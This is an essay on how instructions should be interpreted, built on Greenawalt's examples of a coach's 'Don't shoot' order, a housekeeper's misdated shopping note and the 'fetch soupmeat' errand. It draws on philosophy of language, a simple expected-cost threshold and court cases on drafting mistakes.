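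Some writers object that meaning can't depend on a mental state that may never come to light, citing Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. Greenawalt isn't convinced. He assumes that the coach had one of two intentions, both of which are easy to understand and fit her words moderately well. A player could have found out which it was by asking. Even if nobody ever found out, she had one intention or the other, just as Julius Caesar either ate breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon or didn't, though nobody will ever know which.

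Greenawalt is more troubled that the order's real meaning could then differ from the best possible reading of it. Suppose the coach has encouraged open lay-ups in every close game this season but wants none tonight, and has given no sign of the change. If the coach's intention determines what the order means, Cheryl misunderstands it when she takes an open lay-up, even though nobody in her position could have known what the coach wanted.

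Intention also differs from motive. In an example Greenawalt takes from a law review symposium, a close friend of the coach has bet on the opposing team with a five-point spread, so the coach wants to win by fewer than five. Cheryl's lay-up would make the margin exactly five, and the coach sincerely intends that nobody shoot. Greenawalt says players may be justified in "disobeying" an authority with an improper objective. The word "disobeying" suggests that a bad motive doesn't change what the order means.

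Cheryl may also have a private motive to shoot. In an example by the law professor Deborah DeMott, two more points in her final college game would break a scoring record and help her earn a higher salary as a professional. That motive isn't evidence that the coach meant to let her shoot.

### The reasonable player and the perceptive one

The order might instead mean what a hearer would conclude the coach intended. If the hearer is a reasonable player who knows the situation, this is the ordinary meaning. On this account, the meaning doesn't depend on something hidden, and the order guides Cheryl correctly as long as she knows no more than her teammates do.

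Suppose Cheryl does know more. She has played for this coach for four years and has noticed that the coach always says "not even a lay-up" when she wants no shots at all. Tonight the coach didn't say it. Cheryl should plainly use what she knows. If her job is to follow the coach's intention, Greenawalt thinks it makes more sense to tie the order's meaning to the best assessment of that intention that anyone could make. He finds it confusing to say instead that she rightly acts against the order's meaning, or that the order has a special meaning for her.

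"Anyone" needs limits, because an observer who could see into the coach's mind would just be reporting her intention. Greenawalt limits the assessment to what a player could know. The coach's husband may know what she thinks about lay-ups, but that doesn't affect what the order means to players who can't consult him. If the coach adds "I mean any shot", that becomes part of the order, and so does a clarification in a later time-out. Players can use whatever they have learned by the time they act, so the order's meaning may change during the game even if the coach's intention doesn't.

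Exceptional insight matters less when people have to act together. Suppose a new coach, at a vital moment, shouts the number of an unpromising play, which is close to the number of a much better one. Only Cheryl has played for this coach before, and she knows the coach mixes up play numbers under stress, so she is sure which play the coach wants. But her teammates will run the play they heard, so she should run it too. In the original case she can take an unguarded lay-up without anyone's help, so she doesn't have this problem.

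Greenawalt suggests that the meaning of an order to a group may therefore follow what most of its members understand. One could also say that the coach ordered the better play and that Cheryl departed from the order to stay with her team. Greenawalt describes a related case this way, in which ten players realize that an eleventh will misunderstand an instruction and adjust to what he will do. His mistake doesn't change what the instruction means. But Greenawalt doesn't want to describe every case this way when a perceptive player goes along with ordinary understanding, perhaps because one confused player doesn't determine how a team understands an order, while four players usually do.

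Ordinary understanding also matters when someone reviews a player's actions. An assistant coach watching the recording after the game may think it fair to judge Cheryl by what an ordinary player could have understood, even if an unusually observant one would have understood more.

### When the order gives no answer

Finally, the order may not settle whether Cheryl can shoot. Greenawalt would consider this answer if the considerations on each side were totally indecisive, but if they favored one side on balance, he would hesitate to say that the order had no bearing on her choice. This answer also doesn't help Cheryl, who was looking to the order for guidance.

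"No answer" is more plausible if the coach never thought about lay-ups, a case Greenawalt's simplifying assumption excludes. The example of the children's game showed that people can mean things they haven't thought of, so she may still have meant something about lay-ups. If the players could have predicted that she would say "Of course you take that one", it is fair to say that her order allowed the shot. But if she would have had to make up her mind, she had no intention about lay-ups for Cheryl to discover.

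An account based on hearers can still assign the order a meaning here. Players might reasonably infer from her unqualified words that she wanted no shots at all, though they would be wrong about what she wanted.

### Do words mean things, or do people?

*Intentionalists* hold that an utterance means what the speaker intended by it. Their opponents hold that its meaning depends either on the conventions of the language or on what an audience is in a position to understand. Paul Campos states the intentionalist view in *This Is Not a Sentence* (1995): "Words do not mean; people do." He argues that conventions are tools, which mean nothing until someone uses them. If a cloud happens to look like the word "go", he says, there is no word in the sky and nothing to interpret, because English has a convention for using that word but nobody has used it here.

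Campos also argues against general use. If we want to know how much the tiger at the zoo weighs, it might help a little to be told that tigers in general weigh 375 pounds. But it would be very strange to add that our tiger therefore has two weights, its own and 375 pounds. Campos thinks it is just as strange to say that a particular utterance has a general meaning as well as the one its speaker gave it.

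The tiger example supports looking at this coach rather than at coaches in general, but it doesn't show that we should look only at her intention. The cloud example shows that an order needs someone to give it, but it doesn't follow that this person has complete control over what it means. A check is worthless until someone signs it, but the signer can't change the amount by thinking of a different number. Grice tried to explain word meaning by what speakers mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Legal Interpretation* point out that even if he was right, words wouldn't mean whatever a speaker happened to intend.

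Campos discusses an example from the legal theorist Dennis Patterson in which a diner says "I would like minestrone soup" but intends to order chicken noodle. Patterson says the request is clear and the intention irrelevant. Campos replies that if we know which soup the diner wants, and that people usually ask for it using different words, we know everything that matters for interpretation. His reply is persuasive if the waiter knows this too, but a waiter who doesn't will bring minestrone, and the diner can hardly blame him.

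The audience-based view is strongest on questions of blame. Leth (2019), in *Utterance Interpretation and Actual Intentions*, argues that when a hearer holds a speaker responsible for what she said, her actual intention doesn't matter. The hearer has to show that his interpretation was the most reasonable, given her words, her gestures, their shared background and any other evidence available to him. The speaker's intention still has an indirect role, because the most reasonable interpretation is usually the best guess about it. A player benched for shooting could defend herself by the same standard.

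Intentionalists can accept that hearers must rely on public evidence. Daniel Harris, in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism* (2016), distinguishes what gives an utterance its meaning from how a hearer recognizes that meaning. Cheryl relies on the coach's words, the score and her memory of earlier games as evidence of what the order means. This evidence doesn't give the order its meaning, just as fingerprints don't make anyone guilty. Harris also argues from ambiguity. English allows "I forgot how good beer tastes" to be about how good beer is or about the taste of good beer, and he sees no alternative to the view that the speaker's intention determines which reading is correct.

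Harris is responding to Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, who argue in *Précis of Imagination and Convention* (2016) that the rules of language explain much of what philosophers usually attribute to guesses about what speakers intend. For example, diners order breakfast by saying "Can I have the French toast?", which has the form of a question about ability. Lepore and Stone think that the rules of English give the sentence this second use. Part of their evidence, as Harris reports it, is that "Am I able to have the French toast?" is a much less natural way to make the request, even though it can be used to ask the same question about ability. Harris accepts that convention plays a larger part in such examples than intentionalists have tended to think, but denies that a few examples can show that convention explains every case.

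Lepore and Stone also argue that linguistic rules govern how one sentence connects with the next. Such rules could help Cheryl interpret the order, because the coach followed "Don't shoot" with "run out the clock". If the second clause states the purpose of the first, the order seems to rule out lay-ups, since even a successful one gives the other team the ball with time left. But running out the clock may be only a means of winning. Greenawalt notes that Cheryl's shot serves the coach's objective if that is to win the game, but not if it is to keep the ball from the other team for as long as possible. It is hard to see how a rule of English could settle which objective the coach had.

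Intentionalism also gives a simple account of misunderstanding. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, says that a speaker who makes a request intends the hearer to form an intention to act, partly by recognizing what the speaker wants. The speaker can make the request even if the hearer doesn't understand it. In one of his examples, a person says "you mustn't park here" to describe a local bylaw, and the hearer mistakes this for a command. If the coach meant no shots at all and Cheryl reasonably thought otherwise, Harris can likewise say that Cheryl misunderstood the order. Someone who ties meaning to what a reasonable hearer would understand has to say that the coach failed to give the order she intended. People describe misunderstandings in both ways, often depending on whom they blame.

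Nowak and Michaelson, in *Meta-metasemantics, or the Quest for the One True Metasemantics*, explain that neither side can easily win the dispute because speakers usually know best what they have said but can still be wrong about it. They discuss words like "that", whose reference depends on context. In a shell game, a player waves vaguely toward the shells and says "that one". If bystanders disagree about which shell she chose, they should ask her. But suppose she points clearly at the shell on the left, finds nothing under it, and says she meant the one on the right. Nobody will accept this, even if she has a doctor's note saying that she confuses left and right.

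The coach's authority over what her order means seems to have similar limits. "Don't shoot" leaves some doubt about whether it covers lay-ups, so it makes sense to ask her. If she claimed it meant "shoot whenever you like", her players would be right to reject this, even if she were sincere.

Judges usually have even less reason to defer to a private intention, because they interpret texts that strangers have to follow. In *The ordinary meaning of rules*, Slocum (2015) argues that the ordinary meaning of a legal text must rest on conventions of language, and rejects the view that the text means whatever its author intended. The argument is more convincing for a statute than for a coach talking to players she sees every day.

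### Whether one sense of "the meaning" is enough

Greenawalt doesn't choose one of the six accounts. He considers defining an order's meaning as whatever would lead to the best performance of it, but this has awkward results. The meaning might then depend partly on how angry the coach would be if Cheryl guessed wrong. Two players might also agree about what the coach intended and what her words generally mean, but disagree about whether they have to obey because they have different views of how much authority a coach has. It would be odd to call this a disagreement about the meaning of "Don't shoot".

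Always following the coach's intention would avoid these results, but intention seemed attractive largely because Greenawalt had assumed that Cheryl wanted only to carry out the coach's wishes. If she may also use her own judgment, what the coach conveyed to her seems just as important as what the coach intended. When they disagree about what was conveyed, their views can't be averaged, and we naturally ask how a reasonable person in Cheryl's position would have understood the order.

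Greenawalt tentatively suggests that no single sense of "the meaning" serves every use, and that theorists should say which one they have in mind. Nowak and Michaelson argue similarly that, for words like "that", which cases are central may depend on what we want to know. The legal scholar Richard Fallon lists several things lawyers may call a law's meaning, including its literal, contextual, intended and reasonable meanings. He thinks that choosing among them is partly a question of what courts ought to do, and that facts about language alone can't settle it.

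An intentionalist such as Campos could reply that these are several questions about one order and that only one of them concerns its meaning. It makes little difference to a basketball team which one we call the question of meaning, as long as people don't switch between questions in the middle of an argument. If the coach complains, "I said don't shoot," Cheryl can answer that everyone on the team understood this to allow lay-ups. That answer won't help her if the coach says, "You knew what I meant," because she may have known the coach better than her teammates did.

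## “Shop on Monday”: when the speaker may have misspoken

The parent and the coach both used the words they intended, and left their hearers to work out what those words covered. Sometimes, though, a speaker uses the wrong word. Greenawalt gives the example of a housekeeper, Kent, whose employer, Georgia, has gone away and left him written instructions. In one version, she tells him to shop at 3:00 a.m.

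Unless the household keeps unusual hours, Kent will assume that Georgia meant 3:00 p.m., or conceivably a later hour of the morning. He can easily tell what to do, but it is harder to say what the instruction means. If we say that it means 3:00 p.m., because Georgia wanted that and every reader would know it, we leave out her mistake. Someone who saw the note could sensibly tell her to correct it, and there would be nothing to correct if "3:00 a.m." meant 3:00 p.m. If we say that it means 3:00 a.m., we suggest that Georgia has sent Kent out in the middle of the night and that he ignores her by going in the afternoon. Greenawalt finds each statement misleading by itself. He prefers to say that the language means 3:00 a.m., but that the writer obviously meant 3:00 p.m. and the reader should understand her that way.

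The problem is simpler when a slip doesn't produce a real word. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami suggested to Greenawalt that if someone says "I am going towndown", the literal meaning is obviously that he is going downtown. Greenawalt agrees, but thinks the answer is more debatable when the wrong expression makes sense in context, as "a.m." does. An instruction can make sense even if it is impossible to carry out, as this one would be if the shops were shut at that hour.

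### How hearers recover the intended word

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, the philosopher Donald Davidson explains how hearers understand people who use the wrong word. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". The hearer notices the mistake because the standard reading is absurd, and finds the right word because it sounds similar. Kent has the same kind of clues, since shopping at 3:00 a.m. is absurd and "p.m." differs by one letter from what Georgia wrote.

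Davidson calls a hearer's way of interpreting a speaker a "theory", though the hearer need not be able to state it. The *prior theory* is how the hearer is ready to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and the *passing theory* is how he does interpret her on this occasion. Someone meeting Mrs Malaprop for the first time expects "epitaphs" to mean epitaphs. If he understands her, the word means "epithets" in his passing theory, as she intended. Davidson argues that communication requires only a shared passing theory, and that there are no strict rules for reaching one.

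He also holds that the meaning a word has in a shared passing theory is its literal meaning on that occasion, even if it is far from the dictionary meaning. On this view, "3:00 a.m." in Georgia's note may literally mean 3:00 p.m. The strict literalist uses "literal" differently, to refer to the conventional senses of words. Davidson's view also fits Mrs Malaprop better than Georgia, because Mrs Malaprop would stand by her word if someone read it back to her, while Georgia would cross hers out. That is a good reason to keep saying that Georgia wrote the wrong time.

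Davidson doesn't think speakers can mean whatever they like by a word. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson replies that Humpty Dumpty can't mean this, because he knows Alice has no way to understand him. A speaker can give a word a new meaning only if she believes the hearer has adequate clues to it, and perhaps only if that belief is justified.

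Recent experiments suggest that readers consider both what a writer probably wanted to say and how often people make a particular mistake. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked native English speakers to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant "is" or "gifts". Participants usually changed the verb, which people do get wrong more often than the noun. They were also more likely to change the verb when other people had judged the subject, as written, to be a likely thing to say. A model that combined these expectations with the frequency of each error predicted the corrections better than a model that used only one.

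Readers also repair sentences that contain no mistake. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes studies in which participants often confused who bit whom in "The dog was bitten by the man." Researchers disagree about whether such readers misunderstand the sentence or make the mistake later, when answering questions about it. In either case, readers can respond as if a correctly written sentence had a likelier meaning.

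### Monday or Tuesday

Now suppose Georgia's note tells Kent to shop on Monday. They usually shop on Tuesday, and he knows she often writes one day when she means another. He can't reach her before he has to go. The shops are open on both days, so a stranger would see nothing odd in the note.

If Kent is confident that his employer slipped, Greenawalt thinks Kent will probably go on Tuesday, unless the correction would embarrass her so much that he had better act as if she hadn't slipped. The case is harder if Kent reasonably thinks there is a 55% chance she meant Tuesday and a 45% chance she meant Monday.

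Georgia needn't be very careless for Kent to reach this estimate. Suppose, with figures that are not Greenawalt's, that she wants Tuesday nine times out of ten and Monday otherwise, and that she writes one day when she means the other 12% of the time. Out of 1,000 notes, she would intend Tuesday in 900 and write Monday by mistake in 108 of them. She would intend Monday in the other 100 and write it correctly in 88. So 196 notes would name Monday, and 108 of those, or 55%, would be slips, even though Georgia would get the day right in 88% of all her notes.

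If Kent's only aim were to do what Georgia most probably had in mind, he would go on Tuesday. Greenawalt thinks he might still do better to go on Monday, because Georgia is responsible for stating the day correctly and is likely to blame him more for a wrong correction than for a wrong literal reading. If he goes on Tuesday and she wanted Monday, she may tell him to do what she clearly says unless he is sure she has made a mistake. People underestimate how often they make mistakes and don't enjoy hearing about them. If he goes on Monday and she wanted Tuesday, he can explain that he followed what she wrote, and she will probably accept that the mistake was hers.

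Georgia would be partly right to be annoyed by a wrong correction. If Kent took every "Monday" to mean Tuesday, she could no longer change the day just by saying "Monday." She would have to add that although they usually shop on Tuesday, this time she really does mean Monday.

### How sure Kent needs to be

Greenawalt doesn't give a formula, but some simple arithmetic, which is not his, makes the reasoning easier to follow. Let *p* be the probability that Georgia slipped. Let *a* be the cost of following her words if she did, and *b* the cost of departing from them if she didn't. The expected cost of following the words is *pa*, and the expected cost of departing is (1 − *p*)*b*. Kent should depart only if *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which is the same as:

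*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose that shopping on the wrong day is a loss of 1, and that Georgia's annoyance at a wrong correction adds another 1. Then *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so Kent should depart from the literal instruction only if the probability of a slip is above two thirds.

| | She meant Tuesday (55%) | She meant Monday (45%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent shops on Monday | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
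| Kent shops on Tuesday | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and Kent should go on Tuesday. But at 55%, he should keep to Monday if a wrong correction is even a quarter worse than a wrong literal reading.

The threshold can also be very low. Suppose Georgia's note asks Kent to collect her mother's insulin on Tuesday, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that she meant Monday, when the current supply runs out. Going on Monday would waste a trip and irritate her if she meant Tuesday, but waiting would be dangerous if she meant Monday. With *a* = 50 and *b* = 2, the threshold is about 4%, so he should go on Monday even though he is 95% sure that she wrote what she meant. Greenawalt also says that when an instruction is very important, Kent may serve Georgia best by risking her anger.

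The formula assumes that Kent has only two choices. He should usually telephone Georgia, or go to the pharmacy on both days, if he can. Greenawalt also suggests that a recipient in real doubt might treat the instruction as leaving the choice open and decide on other grounds, such as which day the meat is fresher. The formula is about what Kent should do. Whether it also determines when literal meaning yields to a likelier meaning is a separate question.

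According to Doerfler's *The Scrivener's Error* (2016), American courts correct a drafting mistake in a statute only if the mistake is "absolutely clear", since otherwise they might be rewriting the statute. Doerfler objects that a court can also misinterpret a statute by failing to recognize a mistake. If "absolutely clear" means 95% sure, the formula supports the courts' rule only when a wrong correction is nineteen times as bad as a wrong literal reading.

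Courts have some reason to treat the two errors differently, because a court that rewrites a statute takes over the legislature's role. But enforcing a mistake can also do great harm. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), opponents of the Affordable Care Act relied on a phrase that seemed to limit tax credits to people who bought health insurance on exchanges set up by states. Doerfler thinks the phrase was probably a slip, though not an absolutely clear one, and that the challenge nearly brought down the whole reform.

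Doerfler observes in *High-Stakes Interpretation* that judges find otherwise unambiguous language "less than clear" when a great deal depends on it. The insulin example suggests a more candid way to describe this. The danger to Georgia's mother gives Kent a reason to act on a smaller chance that Georgia misspoke, even though the word "Tuesday" is just as clear as before.

### Georgia's broader intention

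Someone who believes that Kent should always carry out Georgia's intentions can still try to explain why he should go on Monday. Georgia may want people to follow what she writes unless she has clearly made a mistake. If this general wish takes priority over the day she had in mind, Kent carries out her dominant intention by going on Monday, even if she meant Tuesday.

Greenawalt accepts that this explains part of the case. He replies that Kent may also consider things that Georgia's intentions don't reflect, because she may not know how often she misspeaks or how much corrections upset her. If Kent asked her for a policy, she might sincerely tell him to use his common sense and fix her mistakes, then be cross the first time he did. Greenawalt concludes that on matters this complex, subordinates may still judge to some extent for themselves what will work best, even where a superior would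 state a different principle.

Even if Georgia must at least want whatever arrangement works best for them both, as a defender of the intention view could say, Kent still has to work out which arrangement that is. To do so, he needs the same judgment that the appeal to her intention was supposed to replace.

Greenawalt points out that Kent and Georgia both want to stay on good terms, so if Kent considers her touchiness and avoids a quarrel, that benefits her somewhat too. He recognizes that avoiding her anger is not the same as serving her well, which is why it may seem wrong for Kent to consider her touchiness at all.

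A recipient who will never deal with the speaker again has less reason to worry about a quarrel. Suppose Georgia leaves the same note for a temporary helper, who has all of Kent's evidence and also thinks a slip is 55% likely. Greenawalt thinks the helper might do best to follow Georgia's likely intention, while Kent might do best to follow her words. In the formula, the helper's *b* is closer to 1, so the threshold is closer to one half. Such cases are probably rare, because a temporary helper seldom knows an employer well enough to suspect that she wrote the wrong day.

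It is still hard to say what "Shop on Monday" means. If it means Monday, as a reader who didn't know Georgia's habits would conclude, then Kent should go against its meaning when he is sure that she slipped. If it means Tuesday because she intended Tuesday, he may do best to go against its meaning when he is only 55% sure that she slipped. Defining the meaning as whatever Kent should do would make it depend on how touchy Georgia is, which is as awkward as making it depend on the coach's anger.

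### When teammates will follow the words

A recipient should sometimes follow the words even when she is certain that the speaker slipped, as the case of the misspoken play number showed. Cheryl's teammates will run the play they heard, and she can't ask about it because the team has no time-outs left. Greenawalt thinks she should run that play too, even if she is so certain of the slip that she would definitely have departed from the words in Kent's position.

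Kent's formula doesn't fit this case because it assumes that departing from the words does no harm if the speaker did misspeak. Kent can give Georgia what she wanted by going on Tuesday, but Cheryl can't run the better play alone. If she tries it while her four teammates run the other one, the team runs neither properly. Let *c* be the harm from that confusion. Cheryl should depart from the words only if *pa* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If *c* is at least as large as *a*, she should never depart from them, even when *p* is 1.

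Greenawalt notes that one could say the coach intends, above all, that everyone run the same play. This is more convincing than the appeal to Georgia's general wish, since hardly any coach would want one player to run the right play by herself. If all five players had worked with this coach before, and each knew that the others had, they could run the better play together. Otherwise they have to rely on the number they all heard, and some experiments suggest that people read rules more literally when they need to coordinate.

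Greenawalt places statutes somewhere between an instruction to one person and an order to a team that must act at once. A statute affects many people who can't quickly ask the legislature what it meant. But someone confident that the words aren't literal usually has time to explain why to others, and people who respond to a statute differently don't necessarily defeat one another's efforts, as teammates would.

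### Judging the response afterwards

Kent has to choose before he knows which day Georgia meant. Someone who reviews his choice later may know which day she meant, but may also know much less than Kent about her habits. Greenawalt thinks such a reviewer, like the assistant coach watching the recording of Cheryl's game, will give the most weight to what a reasonable person would have understood.

Suppose Kent shops on Tuesday because he is nearly certain that Georgia misspoke. Her brother, who has never noticed her confusing the days, later asks why Kent ignored a plain instruction. Kent can show him old notes with the same mistake, but he can't easily pass on everything he has learned from years of working for her. So he may have made the right choice for reasons that wouldn't satisfy a reviewer. If Georgia turns out to have meant Monday, the brother should still ask whether Kent's belief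 was reasonable at the time. If Kent expects the brother to check, he has another reason to keep to the written day when he is unsure.

Judges also review documents without knowing the writers well. In *Mannai Investment Company Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Company Ltd* (1997), the House of Lords considered a notice that was wrong by one day. A company's lease of premises in London started on 13 January 1992 and let it leave on the third anniversary if it gave at least six months' notice. Rents had fallen and the company wanted to leave, but it gave notice for 12 January 1995 instead of 13 January. Such a notice isn't quite an instruction, but the judges likewise had to choose between the written date and the intended one.

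Lord Goff would have kept to the written date. He accepted that the landlord must have known what the tenant was trying to do, but thought this irrelevant because the parties had agreed that only a notice meeting the terms of the lease could end it. The tenant, he said, had "failed to use the right key". He relied on *Hankey v Clavering* (1942), in which a landlord wrote 21 December instead of 25 December. The Court of Appeal held that the notice failed, even if the recipient was certain that the date was a slip.

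The majority in *Mannai* disagreed and upheld the notice. A case summary, *Minor Irregularity in Break Notice Not Fatal*, quotes the view that courts should read words as a reasonable commercial person would, and that such a person is hostile to technical interpretations. Lord Hoffmann, who was in the majority, gave the example of Mrs Malaprop, whose hearers know that by "an allegory on the banks of the Nile" she means an alligator. But he accepted that some requirements are purely formal, so a notice on pink paper would have failed if the lease had required blue paper.

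The landlord in *Mannai* could see from the lease that the date in the notice was wrong and what it should have been. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes a later case with an even plainer mistake. On 7 November 2018 a landlord gave tenants notice that court proceedings would not begin before 26 November 2017. A county court held that the notice was invalid, but it was later held valid under the principle from *Mannai*. In both cases a reviewer could find the mistake without knowing the writer's habits, as anyone could with Georgia's note about 3:00 a.m. To defend his Tuesday trip in the same way, Kent would first have to show the reviewer how often Georgia confuses the days.

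## “Fetch soupmeat”: when circumstances change after the instruction

Kent's trouble with Monday and Tuesday came from doubt about what Georgia meant when she wrote her note. An instruction can also become hard to follow because something happens later that neither person expected, even if the speaker said exactly what she meant and the hearer understood it. Lawyers usually discuss this problem using an example from the 1830s, an errand to buy meat for soup.

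### Lieber's servant and Eskridge's housekeeper

Francis Lieber, a German-American political scientist, used this errand as an example in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839). A housekeeper gives a servant some money and says, "Fetch some soupmeat." Lieber lists eight things the servant must work out for himself, including that the money is for the butcher and isn't a present, that the meat should be the kind the household usually puts in soup, and that it is for the family to eat, not the servant. If the housekeeper had mentioned all eight, each would have needed further explanation. Searle made much the same point with his hamburger example about 140 years later.

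Lieber wanted people who draft laws to learn from this. English statutes had become so long and repetitive that the statesman Robert Peel told Parliament how much he disliked reading them. Lieber thought the extra words made statutes more obscure, and that a drafter has to trust the reader's common sense and good faith at some point. He wrote that the rules the servant uses are also necessary, though not sufficient, for reading constitutions and treaties.

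William Eskridge's *Fetch Some Soupmeat* (1995) explains that the order usually seems straightforward because the housekeeper and the servant share the same assumptions, and these turn out to be true. Lieber's list concerns these shared assumptions. He did consider changing circumstances elsewhere in his book, asking whether "highway", in laws older than railways, covers a railway. The editor of a later edition reported that a court had said no under a law that punished highway robbery with death, though railways probably were highways for most purposes.

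Eskridge told a longer version of the soupmeat story, in which the shared assumptions stop being true, at a conference of linguists and legal scholars, and Greenawalt quotes it at length. Georgia goes away for many months and tells Kent to fetch soupmeat every Monday from Store X. He does so for several weeks, then switches to Store Y when Store X burns down. Months later, Georgia writes that she is worried about cholesterol and asks him to buy apples, bran and oranges for the children. Judith, the butcher at Store Y, tells him that soupmeat contains more cholesterol than anything else she sells, so he starts buying chicken for the soup. Later, the city rations food and he stops buying meat. Eskridge used the story to defend *dynamic statutory interpretation*, the view that the right reading of a statute may change as circumstances do.

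### The store burns down

Georgia's order has three main parts: buy soupmeat, do it on Monday, and go to Store X. After the fire, Kent can carry out only the first two. Greenawalt has no doubt that Kent is as faithful as he can be if he buys the meat at a similar store nearby, because a person can be faithful to an instruction even when it is impossible to follow every detail.

Many instructions allow small deviations. If Georgia tells Kent to shop at 5:30, he isn't too early at 5:29. Greenawalt thinks Kent still carries out the instruction if a crisis at home delays him until 5:50, at least when the exact time isn't central, but reports that others disagree.

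It is less clear whether Georgia told Kent to go to Store Y. If she had sent him there before, when Store X was closed for a holiday, her instruction may have included Store Y as a substitute. But if neither of them had ever thought about another store, Greenawalt finds it artificial to say that she implicitly directed him to this one. He suggests saying instead that something has been added to the instruction's meaning. Kent could then add to its meaning without Georgia's knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the view that her intention determines what it means.

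Kent could have asked her beforehand, "If Store X burns down, should I buy the meat somewhere else?" She would predictably have said "Of course." If Kent had then asked, "Should I go to Store Y or Store Z?", she might have had to stop and think. This suggests a simpler description, which is that her instruction could cover buying the meat elsewhere without specifying where.

### The letter about cholesterol

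Georgia's letter doesn't contradict her first instruction, since Kent could buy the apples, bran and oranges and keep buying beef. But if Judith is right, Georgia's reason for writing the letter is also a reason to stop buying beef.

Greenawalt sees two obstacles to switching. First, Georgia could have told Kent to stop buying soupmeat, and she didn't. Kent may decide that she didn't know how much cholesterol it contained, or that she was thinking about good things to add to the children's diet and not reviewing what they already ate. Second, beef soup may be nourishing enough to outweigh the danger, so Kent has to be convinced that chicken soup is about as good for the children.

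If Kent does switch to chicken, how to describe what he is doing depends on what "soupmeat" means. If it means any meat for soup, chicken qualifies, and the letter has only cancelled an unspoken preference for beef. If Georgia and Kent have always used the word for beef, Greenawalt would say that Kent follows the spirit of the instruction but doesn't comply with it. Kent isn't disobeying either, because he believes that, given what he and Georgia have since learned, that one term no longer binds him. The word may also have come to mean something like "the best meat for soup", which everyone took to be beef. In that case, buying chicken is a kind of proposal that chicken should now count as soupmeat.

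Kent replaced both Store X and beef with their nearest substitutes, but Greenawalt describes the two changes differently because Store X no longer exists, while beef is still for sale and many people still buy it for soup. Georgia meant beef, Kent knew that, and he could still have bought it. If a cattle disease had emptied the shops of beef, buying chicken would have been much like going to Store Y.

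Kent also takes a greater risk when he buys chicken. He can hardly be wrong about the fire, but Judith may be exaggerating, or Georgia may have considered the beef and decided to keep it. He would then have failed to follow an instruction he could easily have carried out. He also has more time to decide about the beef than he had when he found Store X in ruins, and if he can write to Georgia, he should probably ask her.

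Greenawalt also describes an intermediate case, in which Store X stays open but has new managers and has deteriorated. Kent can still shop there, just as he can still buy beef, but it is no longer the store Georgia had in mind, and in that respect the case is like the one in which the store burned down. If the store got worse gradually, there would be no particular day on which going elsewhere stopped being a departure from her instruction and became a way of carrying it out. Greenawalt concludes that no sharp line separates complying with an instruction from following only its spirit, or interpreting it from justifiably departing from it, although there are clear cases of each.

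### Rationing

Under rationing, Kent can feed the children better by spending the family's coupons on other food. The words of the instruction still call for soupmeat, but he now buys neither beef nor a substitute. One could say he is following the spirit of the instruction, since Georgia wanted the children to have healthy food. Greenawalt thinks this is accurate but not very illuminating, because Kent would have taken that wish for granted anyway.

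Greenawalt asks what Kent would have bought if Georgia had never mentioned soupmeat. Under rationing, Kent would have bought the same food. When he was buying chicken, though, he was still getting meat for soup every week, which he might rarely have done if Georgia hadn't told him to. Greenawalt therefore prefers to say that rationing has made the instruction lose its force. It no longer gives Kent a reason for what he buys, just as the coach's order gave Cheryl no reason to take her easy shot.

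An instruction that has lapsed can take effect again. When rationing ends, Kent should buy meat for soup again, and it should be chicken, because Georgia's worry about cholesterol still applies. Other instructions lapse permanently because the conditions they were meant for never return.

Asking what Kent would have done without the instruction doesn't always give a clear answer. Suppose he makes vegetable soup during rationing, partly because Georgia wanted the children to have soup and partly because it is cheap. Her instruction still influences him somewhat, so it hasn't entirely lapsed, but it would be an exaggeration to say he is carrying it out.

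### Whether the word changes its meaning

If Kent is right to buy chicken and later no meat at all, one might say the instruction's meaning has changed each time. Eskridge and Levi (1995), in *Regulatory Variables and Statutory Interpretation*, report that lawyers and linguists at the conference disagreed about a similar case, an ambulance in a park closed to vehicles. The linguists insisted that an ambulance is still a vehicle, because the word's meaning doesn't change from one moment to the next. Most of the lawyers thought the statute's meaning did change with the circumstances.

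Judith Levi, a linguist, proposed that people applying a statute could treat a term as a *regulatory variable*. Its conventional meaning would stay the same, but its legal effect could vary with the statute's purpose, other public policies, and how much discretion the statute leaves to officials. This describes the errand well, because "soupmeat" never comes to mean lentils, even if Kent is right to buy them.

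Eskridge and Levi accept Schauer's warning that calling a word a variable can disguise a choice, since a word becomes a variable only when someone decides to treat it as one. Krent (1995), in *The Failed Promise of Regulatory Variables*, calls the concept misleading because all statutory language is open to interpretations that nobody could predict. The soupmeat story supports him, since nobody who heard Georgia's order on the first day could have known which part would cause trouble. Eskridge and Levi largely avoid this objection by no longer calling particular words variables and speaking instead of variability in how a statute applies.

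In another of their examples, a teenager rides a bicycle into the park along a path that a later statute expressly sets aside for bicycles. But Georgia's letter never mentions chicken. Kent has to infer from her reason for writing it that she would want him to stop buying beef, so he can't be as sure of his conclusion as the teenager can.

### How broadly to describe the purpose

Each time Kent adapted the instruction, he relied on a broader description of what Georgia wanted. Greenawalt observes that most directives have a range of objectives, from very specific to very abstract. The following table shows how the choice of objective affects what Kent could justify buying.

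| Purpose | Beef from Store Y | Chicken | Lentils | Piano lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have beef for soup | yes | no | no | no |
| Have meat for soup | yes | yes | no | no |
| Feed the children well | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Do what is best for the children | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the purpose of Georgia's instruction is to do what is best for the children, Kent could spend the soup money on piano lessons and claim to be faithful to her. Almost any instruction serves some goal so general that ignoring the instruction might serve that goal better. So if Kent appeals to purpose, there must be some limit on how broadly he may describe it.

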